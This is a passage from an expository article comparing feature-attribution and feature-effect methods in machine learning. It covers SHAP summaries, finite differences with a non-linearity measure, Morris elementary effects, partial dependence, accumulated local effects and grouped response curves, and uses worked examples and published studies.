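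The scores are harder to interpret if the output falls along part of the line, because the weight is negative there and reverses the sign of each slope. In the example at (2, −0.5), x gets about 1.92 and z about 0.42, for a total of 2.33, although the output is the same as at the baseline. The method may well be better at finding the pixels that matter to a classifier, but it does this by giving up the main argument for a contribution score, which is that the scores add up to the output's change from the baseline.

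### A test against known equations

Researchers rarely know what the right scores would be. Higgs and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Lorenz-63 system, three equations derived from a model of fluid convection that have become a standard example of chaos. They trained a small neural network to predict the system's three variables 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the true slope of each future variable with respect to each present one.

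They put the true slopes into the formulas for the slope, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to get three sets of reference scores. They then compared these with the network's scores from seven methods at 500 states of the system. The methods fell into three groups, each closest to its own reference. The first group contained only the slope. The second contained gradient times input and three versions of a technique that passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer. The third contained Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, both with the average state as their baseline.

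Scores generally had the same sign as their own group's reference in 90–100% of cases, and as another group's reference in 65–76%. Their sizes differed much more. The correlation was 0.86–0.99 with their own group's reference, excluding one layer-by-layer method that ignores negative contributions, but only 0.19–0.33 with another group's reference.

Some of the agreement within groups comes from the test's design, because each reference uses the same formula as the method it matches. The low correlations between groups are more informative, because they show that contribution scores and slopes were poor substitutes for each other even in an accurate network with three inputs. The test can't determine which of the two a user should want.

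Higgs and colleagues also found that the network's scores were furthest from the references in the calm regions of the system, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without learning the right dependence on each variable. A contribution score may therefore fully account for an accurate prediction and still misrepresent the physical system.

### Averaging scores over a dataset

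Practitioners often turn the scores for individual predictions into one ranking for the whole model. The SHAP software takes the absolute values of each feature's scores, averages them over the training data and sorts the features by the result. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine learning developers, all of whom used such rankings somewhere in their work.

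Taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect. A feature that adds 1 to half the predictions and subtracts 1 from the other half gets the same average as one that adds 1 to all of them. The average also doesn't show whether a feature has a small effect on every prediction or a large effect on a few.

Okeson and colleagues found the second problem in a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average absolute score (0.73) but were in the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average (0.43) but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range (the difference between a feature's highest and lowest scores), because a few people had unusually large losses.

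Similarly, in a model of mortality risk, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range of scores. When Okeson and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5% of scores, only the white cell count still ranked high, so the red cell count may have mattered mainly for a few unusual patients.

Seven of the developers then looked at the usual ranking for one of these models, followed by four rankings based on different summaries. Five used disagreements between the rankings to find things to investigate. One discovered a group of patients with an implausible diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably a data error. The extra rankings also made the developers less sure that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. Several developers worried about how long comparing the rankings would take. The study suggests how developers might use the extra rankings, but it can't measure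 the benefit because it had only seven participants, who all saw the rankings in the same order.

Some practitioners go further and drop the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that a feature can have a small average absolute score and still affect the output. This can happen because SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of values outside the data, and the model's behavior there can keep the feature's scores small. The paper proposes averaging the scores over every combination of values that the features take individually, whether or not those values occur together. A small average then justifies dropping the feature, but the calculation must include many of the unrealistic cases that critics of the interventional rule want to avoid.

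## The case for a finite difference with a measure of curvature

Someone deciding whether to change a feature usually has a particular change in mind, such as losing 5 kg or adding a room to a house. The useful number is the prediction after the change minus the prediction before it. Scholbeck and colleagues think one number per feature is acceptable if it is the exact effect of a stated change and is reported with a second number that measures how well a straight line fits the model's output over that change.

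Scholbeck and colleagues call the finite difference a forward marginal effect. Economists and medical researchers more often use "marginal effect" to mean the slope, and they tend to read a slope of 3 as "one more unit adds 3". Scholbeck and colleagues object that this reading brings back a step size and can be badly wrong for a curved function. A finite difference gives the exact change in the model's output for the chosen step, whatever the function.

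A finite difference also works for features that have no slope, such as categorical ones. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) present *fmeffects*, an R package that calculates these differences. In one example, they estimate the effect of rain on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., by switching each dry day's weather to rain and recording the change in predicted rentals.

Any part of the model that doesn't involve x, however complicated, cancels in the subtraction and so doesn't change the effect of x. The difference for x can still depend on z if the two interact in the model.

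### Choosing the step

The step size should depend on the question being asked. A change of 1 kg in body weight is easy to understand, but it may have little effect on a patient's health, so a doctor might prefer 5 kg. If nothing in the context suggests a step, Scholbeck and colleagues recommend one unit of the feature as recorded, or a measure of its spread such as one standard deviation.

A large step can move an observation outside the region covered by the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues demonstrate this with a random forest trained on values of x between −5 and 5, where the true relationship was x² plus noise. When they raised x by 1 for every observation, those that started above 4 ended outside the training range, and their differences in prediction no longer followed the pattern of the rest. The differences still described the model exactly, but they were misleading about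 the relationship it was supposed to have learned.

With several features, a combination of values can be unusual even if each value is common, so checking each feature's range isn't enough. One check is to train a classifier to tell real observations from points scattered uniformly over the feature space. If it classifies the end of a step as a scattered point, the analyst can shorten the step or leave out the observation it started from.

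Short steps are safer in this respect, but in a tree model they often stay on one flat piece, so the difference is zero.

### The non-linearity measure

Suppose a patient's predicted diabetes risk rises by 5% if their age goes up by 10 years. If the model is linear over that range, 5 years would add 2.5%. The non-linearity measure is meant to help the analyst judge how far to trust that kind of interpolation.

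Let t be the fraction of the step already taken, from 0 to 1. The secant is the straight line between the predictions at the two ends:

s(t) = f(x, z) + t · [f(x + h, z) − f(x, z)]

The mean prediction along the step is

m = ∫₀¹ f(x + th, z) dt

The measure compares how far the model's output is from each of these:

NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ [f(x + th, z) − s(t)]² dt / ∫₀¹ [f(x + th, z) − m]² dt

A value of 1 means the output follows the secant exactly. A value of 0 means the secant describes the output no better than a horizontal line at the mean prediction, and a negative value means it does worse. The name is a little confusing, since higher values mean a more linear response.

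The formula resembles R² in regression, but it can be negative here because the secant must pass through both ends of the step and can fit the points in between worse than a horizontal line would. A least-squares line never fits worse than a horizontal line on the data used to fit it, so its R² on that data can't be negative.

Scholbeck and colleagues treat values of 0 or less as clearly non-linear and leave the range between 0 and 1 to the analyst's judgement. Where they need a cut-off for "approximately linear", they use 0.9 and admit the choice is debatable.

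The measure also works when several features change together, even when there are too many to plot. The path from the old values to the new ones is a straight line, so, as Löwe and colleagues point out, the measure covers only proportional changes. A measure near 1 for raising age by 10 years and weight by 5 kg supports a claim about raising them by 5 years and 2.5 kg, but not about raising age by 10 years alone.

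### Three steps with the same bend

The following table gives the results of moving x from 0 to 2 in f(x, z) = min(x, 1) + xz. The two middle columns are the integrals in the formula.

| z | Output at x = 0, 1, 2 | Difference | Squared deviation from secant | Squared deviation from mean | NLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.771 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 0, 0, −1 | −1 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.20 |
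| −0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.021 | −3 |

In the last row, the difference is 0 even though the output rises by 0.5 and then falls back as x changes. An analyst who saw only the difference might conclude that x has no effect, but the curvature of −3 shows that it does. Reporting both numbers therefore improves on a contribution score, which is also 0 here for a baseline of x = 0 with the same z, but includes no measure of curvature.

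But the bend is the same in all three rows. The slope falls by 1 at x = 1, where the output is 0.5 above the secant. The measure moves from 0.89 to −3 only because the total variation along the step differs. At z = 2 the measure would be 0.96, and assuming that half the step gives half the effect would still produce an error of 0.5.

The measure gives a straight line's error relative to the change in output. This is sensible if the reader cares about proportions, since an error of 0.5 matters less when the whole change is 3 than when it is 0. It is less suitable if 0.5 is an important amount, such as half a percentage point of risk.

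The measure also differs from the second derivative. The function 20(x − 0.5)² has a second derivative of 40 everywhere, but with a step of 0.1, the measure is above 0.99 starting from x = 0, where the function is steep, and −5 starting from x = 0.45, where the step goes down one side of the minimum and up the other.

### Whether the measure locates the bend

Four response curves from the previous section gave x the same contribution score for a move from 0 to 2. Their finite differences are also the same, but the non-linearity measure distinguishes some of the curves.

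| Response | Output at 1 | Difference from 0 to 2 | NLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise, x/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise, then level, min(x, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Level, then rise, max(x − 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Overshoot, min(2x, 3 − x) | 2 | 1 | −1.8 |

The steady rise and the overshoot are now easy to recognise, but min(x, 1) and max(x − 1, 0) both give a difference of 1 and a measure of 0.2, so the reader can't tell which of them the model has learned. The two call for opposite decisions from someone with a limited budget, because half the step produces the whole benefit with min(x, 1) and none of it with max(x − 1, 0).

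The measure has another weakness with tree models. If the output jumps once, exactly halfway along the step, the measure is 0.67, higher than the 0.2 for the gentler response min(x, 1). If the jump comes nine tenths of the way along, the measure drops to −1.7. If the output doesn't change anywhere on the step, both integrals are 0 and the measure is undefined.

Varying the step size gives more information about location. Scholbeck and colleagues start from a single observation, try many step sizes, and keep those with a measure of at least 0.9. They call the result a local linear trust region, within which a straight line is a reasonable summary. They contrast this with LIME, whose fitted line depends on how widely it samples around the observation. In their example, the model's output was falling at a point where LIME suggested no effect with one sampling width and a positive effect with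 another.

The region extends further past some bends than others. In the example function, starting from x = 0, every step up to 1 has a measure of 1. At z = −0.5, where the output reverses direction at x = 1, the measure falls below 0.9 soon after the bend, once the step is longer than about 1.09. At z = 1, where the slope only drops from 2 to 1, the measure stays at or above 0.9 well past the bend, for steps of up to about 1.87.

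Another way is to take short steps from many starting points. Scholbeck and colleagues did this with a standard test function:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

A support vector machine was trained on 1,000 noise-free observations with ten features, five of them irrelevant. With steps of 0.1, the average differences for x₄ and x₅ were 0.92 and 0.46, close to the true values of 1 and 0.5, and the average for the irrelevant x₆ was about zero. For x₃, the differences were mostly negative below 0.5 and positive above it, and the measure showed strong linearity everywhere except around the turning point.

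These results clearly show the bend in x₃, but seeing it took hundreds of pairs of numbers, arranged by the starting value of x₃. Calculating even one measure requires predictions between the two ends of the step, because the computer uses them to approximate the integrals. An analyst could simply report those predictions, for example by adding the output halfway along the step.

Researchers have also developed a reliability score for attribution patching, so its estimates can carry a warning, as finite differences can.

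### Averages within regions

Analysts often want a single number for a feature's effect across a whole dataset, like the coefficient in a linear model. They usually use the average marginal effect, which is the mean of the effects for each observation. Scholbeck and colleagues argue against it for non-linear models because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out, and because the average may describe very few of the observations.

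One of their simulations has a single feature, x, that ranges from −5 to 5. The output equals x when x is negative and 5 sin(2x) otherwise. Raising x from −3 to −1 adds 2 to the output, and any fraction of that step adds the same fraction of 2. Raising x from 1 to 3 lowers the output by 5.9, but the output has already fallen by 8.3 when x reaches 2. The non-linearity measure for this step is about −0.6. An average effect over both parts of the range would misrepresent the effect in each part.

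They instead propose dividing the data into groups with similar effects. They calculate every observation's finite difference, then train a decision tree to predict those differences from the features. Each final branch of the tree defines a group, such as patients over a certain age. The analyst then reports each group's average effect and average non-linearity measure, with a confidence interval for each.

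A split can reflect a bend or an interaction, depending on which feature the tree uses. When Scholbeck and colleagues added a second feature to their simulated function, the differences for the first feature stayed the same. When they multiplied by the second feature instead, the first feature's effects depended on the second's value, and the tree used the second feature to form groups.

They also tested the approach on 4,898 Portuguese white wines, using a support vector machine that predicts tasters' scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Raising a wine's pH by 0.3 had an average effect of about zero on the predicted score. A tree with a single split then divided the wines by alcohol content. The average effect was 0.12 for wines with at most 11.4% alcohol and −0.39 for stronger wines. The split was the same in all 500 repetitions on random subsets of the data.

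This is good evidence that the overall average hid an interaction between pH and alcohol, which Goldstein and colleagues had already seen in response curves from a different model of the same data. The tree has the advantage of finding the dividing line automatically. The repetitions are weaker evidence that the method works in general, because searching for one split is the easiest case. Löwe and colleagues list the instability of trees as one of the method's limitations. There may also be no homogeneous groups, in which case the tree can only divide a gradual change into arbitrary pieces.

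Averages within groups don't replace individual effects. In the alcohol results, the average effect of raising alcohol was only about 0.06, but the predicted score for one wine with 10.7% alcohol changed a lot as alcohol varied.

### The Morris method

Engineers had a related idea decades earlier. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, wanted to find the important inputs of slow computer simulations with few runs. His method takes finite differences from random starting points and divides each by the step size. He called the results elementary effects:

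E = [f(x + Δ, z) − f(x, z)] / Δ

For each input, the analyst reports the mean and standard deviation of these effects. Many analysts now average the absolute values, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. Within a repetition, each step starts from the run that ended the previous step, so r repetitions with d inputs need only r(d + 1) runs.

A low mean and a low spread mark an input as unimportant. A high mean with a low spread suggests a linear effect that doesn't depend on the other inputs, because the same change has the same result everywhere. A high spread suggests curvature or interaction.

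Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, applied the method to a simple flood model with eight inputs, using 45 runs. One output was how far the river rises above a dyke. Five inputs mattered, and the spreads of their effects were so small compared with the means that Iooss and Lemaître concluded the output was linear and free of interactions. The other output was the cost of the dyke and any flood, which rises as the river nears the top of the dyke and then levels off. Four inputs had strong effects on this cost, with spreads about as large as their means. Three inputs mattered for neither output, so Iooss and Lemaître fixed them at typical values in later analyses.

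The conclusion about the river is only approximately true. The model's formula divides the flow rate by the riverbed's coefficient and other quantities, then raises the result to the power 0.6, so the inputs have curved effects and interact. Over the range of inputs tested, though, the formula is close to linear. A linear regression on 100 further runs had an R² of 0.98 for the river, compared with only 0.70 for the cost. The method correctly distinguished the nearly linear output from the less linear one with very little computation.

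The spread of the elementary effects can't separate curvature from interaction. Suppose the sample contains two steps of size 1 in x. For min(x, 1), starting at x = 0 and x = 1, the elementary effects are 1 and 0. For the product xz, with z = 1 and z = 0, they are also 1 and 0. The means and spreads are identical, although the first function has no interaction and the second is a straight line in x for any given z. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) notes that Morris knew about this limitation.

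Users don't always consider curvature when they interpret a high spread. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) treats a high mean with a high spread as a sign of interaction, and after 44 runs of a model concludes that one input interacts with others. A curved response to that input alone could have produced the same pattern.

The individual effects can distinguish curvature from interaction even when their mean and spread don't. mogp-emulator's *Example*, a page of software documentation, applies the method to x₁ + x₂² + x₂ sin(x₃), with a fourth input that has no effect. After 20 runs, x₁ has a mean of 1 and no spread, as it should. For x₃ the mean is 0.27 and the spread is 0.36, which could indicate either curvature or interaction. Its four elementary effects are about 0.77, 0.31, 0 and 0, and the corresponding values of x₂ are 1, 0.33,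 0 and 0. The effect of x₃ grows with x₂, but the mean and spread don't include which effect occurred at which value of x₂.

Measuring the two causes separately takes more model runs. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that a variance-based analysis, which is generally better at distinguishing the causes, needs at least 14,000 runs for a building simulation with 12 inputs. That is about a hundred times as many as the basic Morris method needs, and ten times as many as a version that also changes inputs in pairs.

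### Feature-Function Curvature Analysis

Differentiable models allow a more direct separation, because different second derivatives measure a feature's own curvature and its interactions. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, replace the single score with four numbers for each feature, all calculated over a dataset:

- Impact is the mean absolute slope.
- Volatility is the variance of the slope.
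- Non-linearity is the mean absolute value of ∂²f/∂x².
- Interaction is the mean absolute value of ∂²f/∂x∂z, added up over all other features z.

Volatility is close to what Morris measured, since an elementary effect with a very small step is a slope. Volatility has the same ambiguity, which the last two numbers are supposed to resolve. A ReLU network has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Najafi and colleagues temporarily replace each ReLU with Softplus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape, which slightly changes the model they are analysing. Interaction also takes a lot of computation for models with many features, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

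Najafi and colleagues tested these scores mostly on artificial loan data in which they had set each feature's role. In one dataset, risk was high for both young and old applicants. Age had a middling average SHAP score of 4.5, but its non-linearity was 6.0, compared with 0.1 for income. In another, the length of credit history mattered almost only in combination with the number of recent inquiries. Its SHAP score was 7.6, slightly above the 6.7 of a feature with a direct linear effect, but its interaction score was 2.4, compared with 0.2 for the linear feature. When they generated new data without the inquiries and trained a new model, the SHAP score of credit history fell to 0.4.

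Another experiment used the numbers to improve a linear model. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, had an R² of 0.009 on data with no simple linear effects. A small neural network trained on the same data had high non-linearity for the debt-to-income ratio and high interaction for two other features. Adding the square of the ratio and the product of the other two features to the regression raised its R² to 0.697.

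The experiment shows that the scores can point to useful new terms, but not that an analyst needs the scores to find them. The table of scores has only four features, which give four squares and six products, so an analyst could have included all ten terms in a ridge regression. A comparison with that simpler approach would have been a stronger test, as would real data with many more features.

The four numbers separate curvature from interaction, which neither the Morris method nor the non-linearity measure can do, but they don't show where a curve bends. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the functions min(x, 1) and max(x − 1, 0) have the same impact, volatility, non-linearity and interaction, because one curve is the other rotated 180 degrees. Taking absolute values also removes the direction of the curvature, so a feature that is risky at both extremes gets the same non-linearity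 as one that is risky only in the middle. Najafi and colleagues advise analysts to plot the response for any feature with a high non-linearity score.

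## The case for showing the whole response curve

Supporters of response curves would start with the plot that Najafi and colleagues recommend as a follow-up. The curve shows the output at every value t of one feature, so a reader can calculate the slope at any point, the finite difference for any step, and the contribution relative to any baseline that differs only in that feature. A reader can't reconstruct the curve from one of these numbers, because many curves share the same slope, difference or contribution.

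A plot of only three points, at x = 0, 1 and 2, is enough to distinguish min(x, 1) from max(x − 1, 0), which the non-linearity measure could not do.

A curve is most useful when the response changes direction several times. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley and Zhu (2016) trained a neural network to predict hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C. In their plot, the effect of the hour of the day peaks around 8 a.m., stays moderate through the late morning and early afternoon, and peaks again at 5 or 6 p.m. A rental company could use this curve to see when to have its bikes ready, but it could not work out those times from a single score for the hour.

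### Computing a curve for each input

Drawing the curve for one input over a grid of K feature values takes K runs of the model, so n inputs take nK runs. Goldstein and colleagues use every observed value of the feature as the grid, so 1,000 inputs need a million runs. Many analysts instead use a few dozen evenly spaced values or quantiles.

In practice, a response curve is a series of finite differences, so it can miss changes in the output between neighbouring points, especially if the grid is coarse. For the example function f(x, z) = min(x, 1) + xz at z = −0.5, a grid with only x = 0 and x = 2 would miss the rise and fall in between.

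Curves for different inputs often start at very different levels, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues fix this by centring. They subtract each curve's value at a common point x\*, usually the feature's lowest or highest observed value:

f(t, z) − f(x\*, z)

They did this for a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston districts from features such as the average age of the homes. The average of the curves for age was almost flat, but the centred curves spread apart, differing by up to 14% of the range of prices at the end of the age range. Colouring the curves by rooms per home suggested a reason. Older homes tended to raise the predicted price in districts with more rooms per home than the median and lower it in the others.

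Plotting the slope of each curve can also help. If the model is a function of x plus a function of z, the slope at a given x is the same for every input, so all the slope curves coincide. Where the curves separate, x interacts with another feature. In the Boston model, the slopes were close to zero for all districts up to an age of about 60 and spread out in both directions above that.

Slope curves can separate curvature from interaction, which the mean and spread in the Morris method can't. In the example function, when z = 1, the slope in x is 2 up to x = 1 and 1 afterwards. When z = −1, it is 0 up to x = 1 and −1 afterwards. Both slopes fall by 1 at x = 1 because min(x, 1) bends there, and they are 2 apart everywhere because of the interaction term xz.

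### Averaging the curves

A plot with a thousand curves is hard to read, so analysts often average them. The result is called partial dependence, and Friedman introduced it in 2001:

PD(t) = (1/n) · Σ f(t, zᵢ)

The sum runs over the n inputs, and zᵢ stands for the other features of input i. Suppose half of the inputs have z = 1 and half have z = −1. The example function then gives these curves:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
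|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| z = −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averaged curve is min(x, 1), because the xz terms cancel. Beyond x = 1, each further unit of x adds 1 to the output for half of the inputs and subtracts 1 for the other half, but the averaged curve is flat, so a reader might conclude that raising x further does nothing. Below x = 1, the averaged curve has a slope of 1, while the curves for individual inputs have slopes of 2 and 0.

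Goldstein and colleagues found the same cancellation in data from 156 patients in a depression trial who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. A tree-based model predicted each patient's symptoms after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other features. Switching the treatment barely changed the prediction on average, but it changed individual patients' predictions by between −3 and +3 points on the Hamilton depression scale, a range Goldstein and colleagues consider highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

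With so few patients, these differences could be artifacts of a flexible model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that curves may diverge because of noise, overfitting or limited data. Goldstein and colleagues checked for this by creating 19 artificial datasets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone. They trained the same kind of model on each and hid the real plot among the 19 artificial ones. A viewer guessing at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, but Goldstein and colleagues found it easy to identify. The test would have been stronger with viewers who had never seen the real plot.

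The test was less clear for the effect of pH on the predicted quality of white wine, where they found only modest evidence of an interaction. Another reason for doubt is that their neural network predicted that higher pH improves strong wines and harms weak ones, while the support vector machine that Scholbeck and colleagues trained on the same data showed the opposite pattern. Both sets of effects may describe their own models correctly, but at most one can be right about how pH affects the quality of wine.

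### Impossible combinations

Drawing a full curve means testing the model on inputs that may never occur. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on data with no cases in which two features were both positive, and the forest still produced smoothly rising curves through that empty region. They suggest marking each curve at the input's actual value, so readers can see where the data stop. In the wine data, the curves for low-alcohol wines turned upward at high pH, but the marks showed that there were no observations in that region.

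Averaging makes this problem harder to see, because PD(t) combines t with the other features of every input, even when the combination is implausible. Apley and Zhu generated 200 points at which x and z were almost equal, with a true output of x + z², and fitted a decision tree. At x = 0.2, partial dependence included cases where z was close to 1. The tree had no data there and greatly overestimated the output, so the averaged curve was much too high.

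One possible solution, averaging the predictions only for inputs whose actual x is close to t, mixes the effects of x and z because z rises along with x. For the model x + z², the average would be about x + x², although the effect of x is just x.

Apley and Zhu's solution, accumulated local effects, averages slopes instead of predictions and then adds them up:

ALE(t) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x at (s, z) | x = s] ds − constant

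The integral runs from the lowest value of x to t, and the expectation is over the values of z that occur together with x = s. The constant shifts the curve so that its mean over the data is zero. In practice, the calculation uses finite differences, so it also works for models without slopes:

1. Divide the range of x into K intervals with about the same number of inputs in each.
2. For each input, calculate the output with x at the upper end of its interval and again with x at the lower end, and subtract.
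3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to t, and shift the curve.

This method handles correlated features better because each input moves only a short distance from its actual value, so the combinations stay realistic. Because z is the same in both predictions, any part of the output that depends only on z cancels in the subtraction. For x + z², every difference equals the width of the interval, and adding the differences up gives the correct straight line.

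The method is also faster. It needs 2n runs of the model regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence needs nK. Apley and Zhu repeated their test with 50 neural networks, each trained on new noisy data. The accumulated curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

The choice of curve also matters in their bike-rental model. One feature, how warm the weather feels, is strongly correlated with the actual temperature and the month. Partial dependence rises with this feature even above 40 degrees Celsius. The accumulated curve peaks at about 26 degrees and then falls, which is easier to believe. Both curves summarize the network correctly, but partial dependence includes its predictions for January days with heatwave temperatures.

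### What accumulated effects don't fix

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles* (Merz, Richman and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two averaged curves have the same shape if x is independent of the other features. Accumulated local effects therefore don't prevent cancellation, and in the example with z = 1 and z = −1, they also give a curve that is flat beyond x = 1.

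If x and z are correlated, the accumulated curve can have a different shape from every individual curve. Suppose that z is −1 whenever x is below 1 and 1 whenever x is above 1. The accumulated curve then has slope 0 below x = 1 and slope 1 above it, so it is max(x − 1, 0), apart from a vertical shift. If the values of z are swapped, the curve is min(2x, 3 − x), which rises and then falls. Partial dependence is min(x, 1) in both cases, provided the two values of z are equally common.

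None of these curves shows what happens to a single input as x goes from 0 to 2. With z = −1, the output stays level and then falls, and with z = 1 it rises all the way. Apley and Zhu warn against reading an accumulated curve as the result of moving one input across the whole range. When two features are correlated and interact strongly, Apley and Zhu doubt that a curve for either one is meaningful on its own, and they recommend plotting the pair's joint effect.

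### Grouping similar curves

Showing every curve keeps opposite effects from cancelling out in an average, but it can produce what *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls a "spaghetti plot". In the paper's example, some curves are U-shaped and others are upside-down U-shaped, and their average is about zero. The individual curves show that the feature matters, but not which other feature determines which way each curve bends.

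A compromise is to divide the inputs into groups with similar curves and plot the average curve for each group. VINE, a method from 2019, clusters curves with similar slopes and then looks for a rule that describes each cluster. *GRANITE* (2026), which puts several such methods into a common framework, describes VINE as minimizing the distance between each slope curve and the average of its cluster. But *REPID* (2022) gives an example where clustering left curves with clearly different shapes in the same group.

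*REPID* instead grows a decision tree that splits the inputs on their other features, much as Scholbeck and colleagues do with finite differences. At each step, it chooses the split that makes the curves within each group most alike. A common measure of how much they still differ is

H = √(average of [hᵢ(t) − h̄(t)]²)

Here hᵢ is the curve for input i minus its own mean, h̄ is the average of these centred curves in the group, and the average under the root is over inputs and values of t.

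For the example function with z = 1 or −1, a single split on z reduces H to zero, and the two plots are exact. If z is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, one split at zero halves H, and splitting both groups in half again reduces H to a quarter of its original value. The tree approximates a gradual interaction with a few steps, and each halving of H doubles the number of plots.

Researchers disagree about whether all features should share the same groups. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, think a model is harder to interpret when each feature has its own groups. Their method, GADGET, finds one set of groups for several features. It works with partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP dependence plots, which plot each input's SHAP score against its feature value. *Interpretability-by-Design with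 Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) argues for separate groups. In a bike-rental model, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, but the effect of humidity doesn't, so shared groups would split the humidity plot unnecessarily.

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents software that identifies which features need separate curves for different groups of inputs, and tests it on a network that predicts hourly bike rentals from 11 features. One averaged curve per feature explained 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Splitting the curves for hour and temperature raised this to 90.2%. The hour curve has two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. The software did not split the working-day feature because splitting the hour curve already accounted for the same interaction.

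This is a large improvement for a few extra plots. But Gkolemis and colleagues go too far when they equate explaining 90.2% of the variance with understanding 90.2% of the model's behaviour. With 9.8% of the variance unexplained, the typical error is still about 31% of the standard deviation of the predictions, and it could be much larger for unusual inputs.

Another option is to build the model from such curves. *Interpretability-by-Design* proposes CALM, a model that adds up one curve per feature and chooses each curve according to the values of other features. On 24 datasets, it never did worse than a baseline with a single curve per feature, and it needed only about eight more curves. On more than half of the datasets, it matched or beat a model that also included terms for pairs of features. Where a CALM is accurate enough, readers don't have to worry about how well the plots represent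 the model, because it consists of the plotted curves.

### Cost, and features without a scale

Curves take little compute for most models of tabular data. Gkolemis and colleagues computed partial dependence for 10,000 inputs and five features in about a quarter of a second. The reader's time is usually the tighter limit, and Herbinger and colleagues warn that a model with many features may need hundreds of plots. Experiments on whether people predict a model better from curves are needed to determine how much of this effort is worthwhile.

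The computation needed to draw every curve becomes a serious problem for images and language models. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, so drawing a 20-point curve for each would take about a million runs. Doing the same for the 2.7 billion neuron activations that Kramár and colleagues counted for one prompt in Chinchilla 70B would take 54 billion. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all of them. Those slopes could be used to choose which features get curves, but this might leave out a saturated feature, because its slope is near zero.

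For some features, it is not clear what the horizontal axis of the plot should be. An analyst can gradually move the numbers that represent "Mary" towards those that represent "John", but the points in between don't correspond to words. A curve would therefore add nothing to the finite difference for a stated replacement. The treatment in the depression trial similarly had only two values, and averaging over patients hid its effect.

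Pixels have a scale, but few people want to know what happens when one gets brighter. Response curves are more promising for features inside a network, because an analyst can strengthen or weaken an activation by any amount, much as Syed and colleagues did with a connection.

### NObSP

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, propose a way to get a function for each feature of a neural network without averaging predictions over a dataset. They write the prediction as a sum of one-feature functions plus a remainder for interactions:

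f(x₁, …, x_d) = b + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d) + remainder

Their method relies on the fact that the final layer of most networks is linear, so the output is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. To find the function for feature x, it works as follows:

1. Run the dataset through the network with every feature except x set to its mean, and record the activations before the final layer.
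2. Run the dataset again with x set to its mean and the other features at their actual values, and record the same activations.
3. Use linear regression to remove everything that the activations from step 2 can explain, both from the network's predictions and from the activations in step 1.
4. Fit what remains of the predictions to what remains of the activations from step 1. The resulting weights convert the activations for any value of x into g(x).

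Networks often use the same units for several features, so without step 3 the method could count the shared part more than once. After this calibration, evaluating g at a new value of x takes one run of the network up to the final layer.

Caicedo and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to predict

y = |x₁| + x₂³ + e^(x₃) + sin(2x₄) + 0 · x₅ + noise

Over three repetitions, the functions recovered by NObSP matched the true ones at 200 new points with an average R² of 0.989. Plotting KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients scores against the feature values gave averages of 0.966 and 0.922. The irrelevant feature x₅ had an average contribution of 0.009 with NObSP, 0.014 with KernelSHAP and 0.022 with Integrated Gradients.

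The true function has no interactions, so this is an easy test for a method that recovers one function per feature. If a network had learned that function perfectly, exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would also recover the right curves, apart from a vertical shift. Any interactions in the trained networks are errors. NObSP puts them in the remainder, whereas the other two methods divide them among the features. The benchmark left out partial dependence and accumulated local effects, which are closer competitors to NObSP.

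On real data, Caicedo and colleagues compared pairs of inputs that differed mainly in one feature and checked whether each method's scores changed by as much as the model's output. NObSP did best on two datasets, but KernelSHAP did best on most of the others. NObSP's functions can't represent interactions, so for the example function with z = 1 and z = −1, the ideal result for x would again be min(x, 1), with xz in the remainder. Readers might take the size of the remainder as a warning, but Caicedo and colleagues found it hard to interpret.

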